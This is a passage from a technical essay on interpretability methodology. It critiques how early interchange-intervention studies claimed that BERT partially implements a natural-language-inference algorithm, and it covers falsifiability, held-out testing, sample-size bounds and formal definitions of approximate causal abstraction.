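The extra training doesn't make the result trivial, though. It taught BERT to classify the relation between two isolated noun phrases, using a separate set of labels, but did not require BERT to compute that relation while processing a full sentence, store it at layer 4 or base its answer on it. The BiLSTM was trained on the same extra examples, and its cliques stayed tiny. Negation, the variable with the second-largest clique, was not taught this way, because the node for "does not" holds a rule for transforming relations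 instead of a relation.

In 2022, Geiger and colleagues went further and trained BERT on the swaps themselves. They chose a single variable, the predicate before negation, and decided in advance to place it above the premise's verb. When they placed it at layer 6 or higher, BERT reached nearly 100% on both ordinary MQNLI examples and the swaps. So BERT can match at least a one-variable version of the algorithm almost completely, and its architecture allows a closer match than the smaller cliques found in 2021.

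The same experiment included a BERT trained instead on extra sentence pairs, which were made by moving predicates from one example to another and labeled using the algorithm. This model also answered MQNLI perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low (the paper gives the values in a plot). It may have kept the relation somewhere else, since the test covered only the locations chosen beforehand. Even so, the model answered perfectly without having the predicted structure at those locations. This is a reason to treat the 2021 swaps as stronger evidence of how BERT reaches its answers than its 88.5% score.

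## Could the early claims have been shown false?

One mismatched swap is enough to fail the exact criterion, and both BERT models failed it. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the models partly match their algorithms, a claim that is much harder to refute. In its loosest form, it is true of almost any network that gets some answers right.

### The form of the claims

In 2020, Geiger and colleagues defined success as a matter of existence. BERT mimics INFER "if there is a map L" from examples to vectors inside BERT for which the swaps come out as INFER predicts. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues likewise asked whether the algorithm matches BERT "for some representation location L". Both definitions then require success on every pair of examples. Settling for partial success adds a second "some":

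*There is some location L and some subset S such that every swap within S gives the predicted output.*

Finding one example confirms a statement like this, but a failed search does not refute it, because the search may have missed the right location or subset. Similarly, if a biologist says that some lake in Finland contains a certain fish, finding one would prove the claim, but failing to find any in a hundred lakes would not disprove it.

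BERT has a finite number of locations and MoNLI a finite number of examples, so a computer could in principle check every possible map. But the 2020 definition lets each example have its own location, so 36 candidate locations and 2,678 examples give 36^2,678 possible maps, a number with more than 4,000 digits. The researchers cut this to 36 by assuming that all examples share one location, and even then they could run the full set of swaps at only one of the 36.

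### A subset that comes for free

The loosest version of the claim also follows from accuracy alone. One of the 36 candidates is the top-layer vector above the starting marker. BERT computes its answer from this vector, so copying it from the source makes BERT give the source's answer. The subset can be all the examples without "not" that BERT answers correctly. For these, INFER's answer is just the value of lexrel, so after a swap INFER gives the source's answer too. BERT and INFER therefore agree after every swap, and many swaps change the output. The subset contains both values of lexrel, which is all the 2020 definition requires.

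The BERT model before it was fine-tuned on MoNLI shows how little this means. It correctly labeled 94.4% of the 1,476 examples without "not", so about 1,393 examples would form a subset on which it implements INFER by definition. That subset would be 14 times the size of the largest one in the study, even though the model ignored negation almost completely. The fine-tuned model should also have large subsets of this kind, but Geiger and colleagues don't mention any. Their sampling favored a different location, and they don't give the clustering scores that might explain why.

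Their appendix describes a result that would have counted against the claim, in which no two examples swap successfully. But that result is almost impossible, because many swaps succeed even at a location that has no effect on the output or at one that holds the final answer.

### How the 2020 study explained its small subsets

In all four of its caveats, the 2020 study attributes the small size of the subsets to the search rather than to BERT. In the appendix, the researchers even explain in advance that, because of all the assumptions, they might find a match only on a subset.

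So the paper took a success as evidence about BERT but attributed a shortfall to the search. The same caveats would have applied if the largest subset had contained 40 examples, or 15. According to the appendix, a rough method is fine for finding a clique that is "large enough", but it gives no minimum size.

The caveats may all be true, but the researchers named no result that would have led them to the opposite conclusion. In the same year, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers across the field too rarely stated "concrete null and alternative outcomes". They mainly criticized methods that rely on suggestive pictures of what a network responds to.

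Interventions improve on pictures, but Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, still rate the hypotheses behind causal methods as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. They ask for a component that behaves the same way across inputs, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. INFER predicts the effect of every swap, but the early studies lacked clear criteria for success and failure.

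### In defense of the early studies

The search could still have produced evidence against the claim about the fine-tuned BERT, which might not have beaten the baseline models. In 2021, the search found little in one baseline, the BiLSTM, whose largest cliques were tiny next to BERT's. The researchers also used a BERT with no fine-tuning as a second baseline, and they concluded that the baseline models fail to realize the tree's structure.

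Reporting that something exists is also normal in exploratory research. The researchers were introducing a method and needed to know whether it could find anything. In 2020 they described methods of this kind as "not yet well understood", and in 2021 they called their work a "suggestive case study". Leavitt and Morcos don't object to starting from a hunch, as long as someone then turns it into a hypothesis that can be shown false. I think this is a good defense of the two papers, but it doesn't justify citing them as tests of whether BERT implements the algorithm.

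### Four versions of the claim

The claim about lexrel can be stated in ways that are easier or harder to refute. The 36 locations and 13 words in this table come from the 2020 study, and the other numbers are illustrations.

| Version | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare existence | Some location in BERT matches INFER on some subset that includes a changed output. | Checking every location and every subset without finding one |
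| Minimum size | One of the 36 candidate locations matches INFER on a subset of at least 50 examples. | A complete search of the 36 locations that finds no such subset |
| Named location | The vector at layer 3 above the changed word in the hypothesis matches INFER on new sentences about the same 13 words. | New sentences about these words for which most swaps fail |
| Fixed test | At that location, at least 90% of swaps match INFER, for random pairs of new sentences, half of them with "not", and with half of the pairs impactful. | A success rate clearly below 90% |

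The 2020 conclusion that BERT "at least partially embeds" the theory means only that BERT embeds some part of it. The paper calculates that random edges would almost never produce a clique of more than 20, which suggests a minimum size, but it doesn't present 20 as a threshold BERT had to exceed.

The 2021 conclusion comes closer to the minimum-size version. The researchers listed the candidate locations for each variable, and the BiLSTM's cliques served as a rough threshold. Neither paper tested a location chosen in advance. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues chose one beforehand, but they then trained BERT to use it.

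The fixed test must specify the inputs because the success rate depends on them. If no sentence contains "not", the top-layer vector above the starting marker passes easily. If few pairs are impactful, a location that does nothing can pass.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

In 2020, the researchers chose the location, the search parameter α and the subsets using the same examples they then used as evidence. All 9,506 swaps within the largest subset succeeded, but they had to, because the search put two examples in the same subset only if swaps between them succeeded. The result correctly describes the 98 examples in that subset, but the study didn't test whether it holds for any others.

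The 2021 study has the same problem. For each variable, it reported the location with the largest clique, using the same 1,000 examples to find the clique and to measure it. It also left out every example that BERT answered incorrectly.

Choosing the best of many results tends to select one inflated by luck. Suppose swaps succeed exactly half the time at all 36 locations, and we test each location with 100 random swaps. The best location will score about 61% on average, through luck alone. If we run 100 new swaps there, we should expect about 50%. Choosing a subset of examples leaves far more room for luck, because 2,678 examples have 2^2,678 subsets.

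*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show that a dead salmon responded to photographs of people. The analysis had tested many tiny brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper applies this lesson to neural networks, arguing that when many explanations fit the data equally well, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the explanations considered.

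Psychologists responded to similar problems with preregistration, writing down the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. Geiger and colleagues openly moved from a full match to a partial one, but they had no threshold for the partial match either.

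### What a held-out test would have looked like

The 2020 researchers had already run such a test on BERT's answers, using different words for fine-tuning and testing. But for the swaps, they used all of MoNLI, including the examples they had set aside for fine-tuning.

1. Use half of the examples to choose the location and α and to find the subset.
2. Describe the subset in a way that applies to new sentences, for example by listing the 13 words.
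3. Write new sentences that fit the description. The authors had made MoNLI by taking sentences from SNLI and replacing a noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so they could have made more.
4. Run the swaps between the new sentences, with and without "not", and compare the success rate with a threshold chosen in advance.

If the largest subset reflects one part of the vocabulary, as the authors concluded, swaps between new sentences about the same words should succeed about as often as swaps between the old ones. If they succeed no more often than swaps between sentences about other words, the pattern probably came from the search that found the subset.

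Later researchers have built parts of this into their methods. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate variables in language models. One of its tests uses 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The source has no carried 1, so copying its carry variable into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Entrants submitted a location and a way of extracting the variable from it, so each entry was a claim about a specific location, and the organizers ran the swaps.

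*PLOT* (2026) tunes a method and then tests it on separate pairs. It reports one score for pairs in which the source changes the variable and another for pairs in which it doesn't. According to the paper, earlier studies mixed the two kinds of pair, so a method that had found nothing could still get a high average.

### How many swaps a sharp claim needs

A claim with a threshold also needs a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the average over a stated population of inputs and swaps. Each swap in a random sample then scores 1 or 0, and the problem becomes much like estimating a percentage from an opinion poll. To get within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to run

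$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

swaps. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400. The size of the population makes no difference.

By this formula, the 2020 study could have made a much more informative measurement with fewer swaps. Dividing δ by 36, so that all 36 margins hold at once, raises the requirement to about 36,400 swaps per location. That is 1.3 million swaps for all 36 locations, less than a fifth of the roughly 7 million that the study ran at one location. These swaps would have given the IIA of every candidate to within a percentage point, but not the complete graph needed for finding cliques.

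The formula works only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps beforehand. A researcher who keeps checking and stops when the results look good will get too many favorable results. Asiaee therefore also gives margins that hold however often the researcher checks. The simplest kind requires many swaps, about 139,000 for a margin of 0.01 by its formula.

We can also narrow down the IIA by treating the swaps as a series of bets. For each possible value of the IIA, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on the swaps at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so we can rule out any value for which that happens. In Asiaee's experiments, this method cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

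One of these experiments shows why a claim has to specify the population of swaps. Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. A claim of at least 90% agreement would therefore be true for the first population and false for the second.

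Asiaee's method also lets researchers sample more heavily where they expect the algorithm to fail, then give those swaps less weight so that the average still describes the original population. This keeps the margins valid but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of swaps needed. In one test of whether agreement exceeded 90%, plain random sampling typically needed 1,217 swaps, while a sampler guided by earlier failures needed 3,800.

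None of this shows that the algorithm is the right one. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score accurately from knowing that the score reflects the network's causal structure. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, similarly criticizes studies that cite the accuracy of an alignment search as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two.

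### Predicting behavior on new inputs

If researchers have found how a network solves a task, they should be able to predict when it will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, using five tasks for which earlier work had proposed at least part of an algorithm. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. The proposed algorithm checks the price against each amount and answers yes if both checks pass.

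The method first located the algorithm's variables using 10,000 pairs of ordinary inputs that the model had answered correctly. It then took a new input, copied its value for a variable into runs on inputs from that set, and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm predicts. If they did, the method predicted that the model's answer to the new input was right.

For most tasks, the test sets had 1,024 inputs, and the model had answered half of them incorrectly. In ten further settings, the researchers changed a detail that should not affect the algorithm, such as the currency sign or the wording of the question. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. These are the results for the price task.

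| Method | Ordinary inputs | Different currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the algorithm's variables | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| The model's own confidence, at its best setting | 0.804 | 0.631 |

The probe did best on ordinary inputs, but after the change of currency sign it did no better than the model's confidence. The swap-based method's score fell much less. It did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. One exception was a task about recognizing passages from *Harry Potter*, where the model's confidence scored 0.931 on longer passages and the swap-based method scored 0.860.

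Locations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this pattern no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some locations in early layers had a very high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values correctly whether or not its final answer is right. They propose using predictions to choose between locations with similar IIA.

The 2020 study had the data for a test like this. Its fine-tuned BERT gave wrong answers on 20 of the 200 held-out examples containing "not". If the vector at layer 3 holds lexrel and BERT relies on it, swaps from those 20 examples should fail more often than swaps from the other 180. A negative result would not settle the question, because BERT might get lexrel right and then mishandle the "not". But the researchers would have had to predict which examples would fail.

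## What can the word "partially" mean here?

When the results of some swaps match an algorithm's predictions and others don't, the network may "partially" implement the algorithm in at least four different ways. The addition algorithm from the first section has one variable for x + y and another for z. Suppose we hypothesize that the network stores x + y at location L1 and z at L2, and only some of the swaps have the predicted results.

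| Kind of partial fit | What it would look like in the adding network |
|---|---|
| Exact fit on some inputs | L1 plays the role of x + y whenever x is below 5, and does something else otherwise. |
| Fit for some of the variables | L1 plays the role of x + y on every input, but no location plays the role of z. |
| Near-fit on all inputs | L1 plays the role of x + y throughout, with a few failures scattered over all kinds of input. |
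| Part of the variable's effect | L1 passes on x, while y reaches the output by a route that bypasses L1. |

The difference affects how far we can rely on the algorithm. If the fit is exact for small x, we can rely on the algorithm on those inputs and need a different one for the rest. If the failures are scattered, we can use it on any input, but never with full confidence. If L1 carries only x, the algorithm misdescribes L1 even on the inputs where the swaps succeed.

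The 2020 study offers evidence only of an exact fit on some inputs. INFER has a single intermediate variable, so the network couldn't fit some intermediate variables but not others. The overall success rate would have shown a near-fit on all of MoNLI, but Geiger and colleagues didn't report that rate. They also didn't test whether their location carries the whole effect of lexrel. Their caveat about whole vectors was instead that the location may carry too much.

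In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues tested one variable at a time and found a separate subset of inputs for each, so their result combines exact fit on some inputs with fit for some variables. Their wording is less clear, because "realizes parts of" the tree suggests a fit for some variables, but in another version of the abstract they wrote that BERT "successfully realizes the approximate causal structure". This suggests a near-fit on all inputs, which a clique of 383 out of 1,000 examples cannot establish.

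*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a relation somewhat like exact fit on some inputs. In this relation, called "interchange abstraction", the exact criterion has to hold only for internal states that arise from the network's own runs, or for a subset of those states.

### Why one score cannot tell them apart

Suppose 1,000 inputs are split into two groups of 500, and a swap succeeds exactly when both inputs are in the same group. Of the million ordered pairs, 2 × 500² = 500,000 lie within a group, so the IIA is 50%. The graph of successful pairs consists of two cliques of 500.

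Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pair of inputs succeeds, in both directions at once. The IIA is again about 50%, but the expected number of cliques with k members is

$$\binom{1000}{k} \times 2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

The expected number of interchange-consistent subsets of size k is about 17 for k = 15 and about 0.03 for k = 16, so the largest will usually have 15 inputs. (With a separate coin toss for each direction, it would have only 8 or 9.) A score of 50% can therefore accompany a largest subset of either 500 inputs or 15.

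Averaging over variables hides just as much. If one of an algorithm's two variables passes every swap and the other fails every swap, the average is also 50%.

Clique sizes help, but they also can't show on their own that a network computes the algorithm's intermediate value. Let x take ten values, y be 0 or 1, and z take 50 values, which makes 1,000 inputs. Suppose L1 carries only x. After a swap, the network adds the source's x to the base's y and z, while the algorithm adds the source's x and y to the base's z. The two agree exactly when base and source have the same y. Half of the swaps therefore succeed, and the inputs form two groups of 500 within which every swap succeeds, even though L1 never holds x + y.

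The same graph would appear if L1 did hold x + y but in two formats, one for y = 0 and one for y = 1, and the later layers could read only the format that matches the base input's value of y. To distinguish these cases, we have to look at what the network outputs when a swap fails. If L1 carries only x, every wrong answer is off by exactly 1, which we would have no reason to expect with two formats.

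Scores that researchers use have this problem too. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a location holds one attribute of a city, such as its language, separately from the others. Its score is the average of two numbers. The first is how often a swap changes the model's answer about the language to the source city's language, and the second is how often answers about other attributes, such as the continent, stay the same. A location with no effect scores near 0% on the first and near 100% on the second, while a location that carries everything about the city does roughly the reverse, so both average about 50%.

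### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

In 2026, Li and colleagues returned to the cliques of the early studies, this time to find out what is wrong with a hypothesis. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, choose a location, run the swaps between all pairs in a sample, and search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs succeed in both directions. A true clique would require every pair to succeed.

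One of the tests uses the GPT-2 model from the first section, which evaluates the formula "(1 and 2) or 3". It starts with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable is the final answer. The inputs split into two groups according to whether "1 and 2" is true, and one location in layer 7 turned out to track only fact 3, which is one branch of the formula. Its IIA under the crude hypothesis was still about 0.78, which could be misread as showing that the location mostly holds the answer.

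After a swap at such a location, the network should combine the base's "1 and 2" with the source's fact 3, whereas the hypothesis predicts that it will give the source's answer.

| | Source: "1 and 2" is false | Source: "1 and 2" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Base: "1 and 2" is false | always match | match only if fact 3 is true in the source |
| Base: "1 and 2" is true | match only if fact 3 is true in the source | always match |

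Each fact is true about half the time, so "1 and 2" is true for about a quarter of the inputs. Base and source then agree on "1 and 2" in 10/16 of pairs, and all of these swaps match. Half of the other 6/16 match. A location that carried fact 3 perfectly and nothing else would therefore have an IIA of 13/16, or about 81%, close to the measured 78%. The score reflects a location that carries part of the variable's effect.

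Another of their tests concerns how a language model tracks who did what. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list and retrieves the name from that position. If the source question is about the second statement, a swap should make the model answer with the second name in the base list.

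Only 24% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The successes were concentrated among questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the failures among questions about the six in between.

### Predicting where the algorithm will work

A group found by searching through the results could be an accident of the sample. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict whether inputs not used in training belong to the consistent group. The classifiers use properties of the input or of the network's activations, but not the results of any swaps.

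For the list task, one classifier used only the position of the statement in question. It learned to classify the first three positions and the last as good, and the rest as not good. Among the inputs this rule selected, 90% of swaps succeeded, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions.

A second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network trained to break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The figures for the inputs it selected were 98% and 97%. This classifier predicts better than the rule about positions, but the inputs it selects are harder to describe in words.

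This comes close to the held-out test that the 2020 study lacked. It shows that the boundary between success and failure is a stable property of the inputs, but not that the hypothesis is right inside the boundary. In the logic task, classifiers also predicted the groups well, even though the location held fact 3 and not the answer.

### Several mechanisms at once

The hypothesis about positions had worked well in earlier studies of lists with two or three items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested it on lists of up to 20 items and found that position is only one of three mechanisms the models use. They chose pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer.

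In the main example, the base list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the source list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the vector at the last token of the source into the base run.

| What the vector passes on | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
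| The position of the relevant statement (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself, since both lead to "pie". To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word missing from the base list. The model did not output "cod", which is consistent with a pointer that has no target in the base list. When they made the same swap one layer later, the model did output "cod", so by then the vector held the answer.

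With 20 items, position determined the answer almost by itself at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were close to the predicted position, so the position information seems to blur rather than disappear. The name and the pointer compensate for this, in proportions that depend on which word in the statement the question asks for. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

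The researchers then built an algorithm that uses all three mechanisms. It gives each item i in the list a score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the position, the name and the pointer select. The first term is a bell curve centered on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P's place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a bonus to a single item, and the size of the bonus also depends on that item's place in the list. The researchers fitted the weights and widths to the results of swaps and tested the algorithm on combinations they had held out.

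One measure compares an algorithm's predicted probabilities with the model's, and is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The combined algorithm averaged 0.95 on this measure. The position hypothesis averaged 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

That comparison somewhat understates how well position explains the behavior, because the position hypothesis had to put all its probability on a single item. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the kind of question. Position therefore explains a good deal of the behavior, though clearly less than the three mechanisms together.

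So the location passes on three signals, and their relative strength changes along the list. The rule "first three or last" correctly describes where the position hypothesis works, but it leaves out the other two signals. The earlier studies used lists too short to have much of a middle, so the same hypothesis looked complete.

### Dividing the inputs among several algorithms

A network might also use different algorithms for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or "a completely misleading explanation". They consider the exact subsets of the early studies too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as a total failure. They instead divide the inputs among several algorithms.

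In one illustration, a network that sums x, y and z adds x and y first when x is at most 3, adds y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once when x is larger. The method assigns any inputs that fit none of the candidate algorithms to a trivial one, which is always right but explains nothing because it goes straight from the input to the answer with no intermediate steps.

A result then consists of two numbers, the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm and the IIA on those inputs. Researchers can set a minimum IIA and see how many inputs they can explain at that level, and this number falls as the minimum rises.

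They applied this to a GPT-2 model that evaluates expressions such as "not (not true and false)", with 64 possible inputs. One natural algorithm evaluates the expression inside the parentheses and then applies the outer "not". Another first uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns "and" into "or". The researchers tested the intermediate steps of both algorithms as separate hypotheses.

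When every swap had to succeed, no single hypothesis tested covered more than about half of the 64 inputs. One pair of hypotheses covered 48 inputs (75%), and another pair covered 56 (88%). When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, each hypothesis covered all 64 inputs by itself. A researcher who accepted 80% could have presented any of them as the explanation.

Some of the advantage of combining hypotheses is built into the method. The search starts with the largest group of inputs that any one hypothesis covers and then adds inputs from the remainder, so a combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member. The method also checks swaps only within each group, so a swap between groups might fail.

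### Real domains and gerrymandered subsets

A subset of inputs is gerrymandered, like an electoral district drawn to include the voters a politician wants, if its members have nothing in common except that swaps between them succeeded. In a real domain of the algorithm, the members share something that explains the success and that we can recognize in new inputs.

High agreement within a group of inputs is not enough to show that a network implements the algorithm on that group. In another test, Li and colleagues used city prompts from the dataset of Huang and colleagues and trained a method to find the part of a vector in Llama-3.1-8B that holds a city's language. On held-out pairs, the IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. When the base and source cities share a language, the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the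 same, so a location with no effect would score 100%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the method failed to capture language in general and preserved only a few coarse clusters. They still describe the two groups as regions where the representation is highly faithful, but swaps within a single language cannot support that description. A classifier sorted new cities into the groups with 90% accuracy, which suggests that the model's activations distinguish these languages, but not that the location controls the answer.

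The 2020 study's rule that a subset must contain both values of lexrel would exclude the English and Spanish groups. *MIB* uses a different safeguard in its version of the city task. Half of the base prompts are about the attribute being swapped and half are about another attribute, so a location with no effect cannot score high just by leaving answers unchanged.

The logic task has a similar problem. In the group where "1 and 2" is true, the final answer is always true, so swapping the answer within that group should change nothing. Li and colleagues later repeated the procedure with "1 and 2" as the variable and found a group in which fact 1 is always false. "1 and 2" is then always false too, so again no swap within the group should have an effect.

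In the group where "1 and 2" is false, swaps do change the output, the group has a simple description, and a classifier can recognize new members. But on these inputs the answer is the same as fact 3, so we can't tell from the swaps whether the location holds the answer or fact 3. Similarly, the rule that every fourth year is a leap year works for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing it on those years wouldn't reveal that 1900 and 2100 are exceptions.

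The position hypothesis has a better claim to a real domain. The good region includes four different positions, so many swaps within it should change the answer. A short rule describes the region and works for new prompts. Information about position is also sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle, which gives an independent reason for the boundary.

The largest subset from 2020 falls in between. Its examples share a small vocabulary, but nobody tested new sentences with those words. For the 383 examples from 2021, Geiger and colleagues discuss the size of the clique and its location in BERT, but not what the examples have in common, so it is hard to say what kind of domain they form, if they form one at all.

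A researcher can also gerrymander the algorithm by writing in an exception for every failure. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues point out a problem with always preferring the algorithm that matches the network exactly. Suppose a network treats two different shapes as the same and gives a wrong answer. We would like to say that it misrepresents the shapes, but if the algorithm has an exception for that pair, the network is following the algorithm correctly, so it has made no mistake.

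They give two reasons why the simpler algorithm might be the better explanation. It may predict new cases better, and the larger system may tend to correct the network's wrong answers, which would move the network toward the simple algorithm. Both reasons apply when the algorithm fits with few exceptions, but they are much weaker when it fails on most pairs of inputs.

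## How was approximate implementation defined mathematically?

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defined approximate abstraction by extending the exact theory to cases where the simpler model is only roughly right. Although this definition existed before the first BERT study appeared, both BERT studies used the exact relation and looked for subsets of the examples on which it holds. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) later described this as a way around the all-or-nothing nature of the exact definition.

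The basic 2019 definition loosens the exact criterion by allowing small errors, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) allows infrequent errors. A network can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Two routes to the same prediction

Beckers and colleagues use El Niño, a recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific, as their example. A detailed model computes a map of sea surface temperatures from a map of wind speeds. A coarse model replaces each map with a variable that has far fewer possible values, one of which corresponds to El Niño.

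Suppose we set the winds to a particular pattern and want a coarse description of the temperatures that follow. We can get one in two ways:

- Run the detailed model on those winds, then translate the resulting temperature map into the coarse variable.
- Translate the winds into the coarse variable, then run the coarse model.

If the coarse model is an exact abstraction, both routes always give the same answer. If it isn't, we can measure the distance between the two answers, repeat this for every intervention and every set of outside conditions, and keep the largest distance. In slightly simplified notation,

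$$d(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{H}) = \max_{i,\,u} \; D\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i(u)),\ \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(u)\big).$$

As before, $\mathcal{L}$ is the detailed model, $\mathcal{H}$ is the coarse one, and τ and ω translate states and interventions. We write u for the outside conditions (for a network, the base input) and D for the distance between two states of the coarse model. $\mathcal{H}$ is an α-approximate abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if the largest distance between the translated state of $\mathcal{L}$ and the state of $\mathcal{H}$ under corresponding interventions is at most α. When α = 0, this is exact abstraction.

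Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave D unspecified, because researchers care about different things. If a model predicts several facts about a person, one researcher may ignore errors about gender and another may ignore errors about height. Two models can therefore be close by one researcher's measure and far apart by the other's.

This basic definition would not have helped much with MoNLI. For labels such as "entailment" and "neutral", the obvious distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. The largest distance is then 0 if every swap succeeds and 1 if even one fails, which is the same as the exact criterion. A distance based on BERT's label probabilities would be more gradual, but a single confident mistake would still push the largest distance close to its upper limit.

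### Bringing in probabilities

The same paper also has probabilistic definitions that would have suited the BERT studies better. One version assigns a probability to each set of outside conditions and averages the distance over them. In another, researchers choose an error size β that they consider serious and calculate how often the error is at least that large. Both versions still use the result for the worst intervention.

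One coarse intervention can correspond to many detailed ones, some of them unrealistic. For example, you could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will not do that. In a further version of the definition, Beckers and colleagues therefore assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. They average the error over these ways and over the outside conditions, then take the largest average for any coarse intervention.

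In the addition example, we can set S1 to 9 by copying the vector at L1 from any of the 100 inputs whose first two digits add up to 9. This version of the definition averages the error over those 100 sources and all 1,000 bases. It does the same for each of the 19 possible values of S1 and takes the value with the largest average error.

For INFER, the only two averages to compare would be the failure rates when a swap sets lexrel to "forward" and when it sets lexrel to "reverse". The 2020 study ran all the swaps needed to calculate both at its chosen location, but it doesn't report either rate.

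### IIA as an average error

IIA averages over the interventions too, which none of the 2019 definitions does. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues pointed out that no existing notion of approximate abstraction covered IIA, and they added one that averages the distance over all interchange interventions, weighting each equally.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Geiger and colleagues replaced this with a more general definition, which they call approximate transformation. The researcher chooses a function Sim that compares two states of the algorithm, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the average, that reduces all the comparisons to one number:

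$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\big[\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i),\ \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\big].$$

To get IIA, let Sim be 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same final output and 0 if they don't, and let the statistic be the average. Since every swap either matches or fails,

$$\text{IIA} = P(\text{same output}) = 1 - P(\text{different output}).$$

The last term is the average error when a match counts as 0 and a failure counts as 1, so an IIA of 80% means an average error of 0.2 under the chosen distribution of swaps.

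The paper's example compares a model that adds any two whole numbers with one that adds only multiples of 10. We translate from the first model to the second by rounding each number down to a multiple of 10. For 27 + 15, the first model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the second gives 20 + 10 = 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. If all last digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5. The largest error is 10, and the results match exactly 55% of the time.

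The definition also includes a cutoff η, and the simpler model counts as an η-approximate abstraction if the number is above it. That makes sense for a measure of agreement such as IIA, but for an error such as the 4.5 in this example, the cutoff would have to be an upper limit.

The clique sizes from the early studies cannot be converted into IIA. The largest clique in the 2021 study has 383 of 1,000 examples, so at least 383² = 146,689 of the million swaps succeeded. Each of the other 617 examples also gives a successful swap when it is both base and source, so the IIA was at least 14.7%. By Turán's theorem in graph theory, a graph of 1,000 nodes with no clique larger than 383 must lack at least 851 edges, so the IIA could have been as high as 99.9%.

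### One failed swap in a million

Four hypothetical networks, each tested for whether L1 holds S1 = x + y, show how far the measures can diverge on the three-digit addition task. The task has a million pairs of base and source inputs, and its correct outputs run from 0 to 27.

- In network A, every swap succeeds except one. With (4, 7, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 5) as the source, the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 27.
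- In network B, every output is 1 too high, with or without a swap.
- In network C, L1 carries only x, and y reaches the output by another route.
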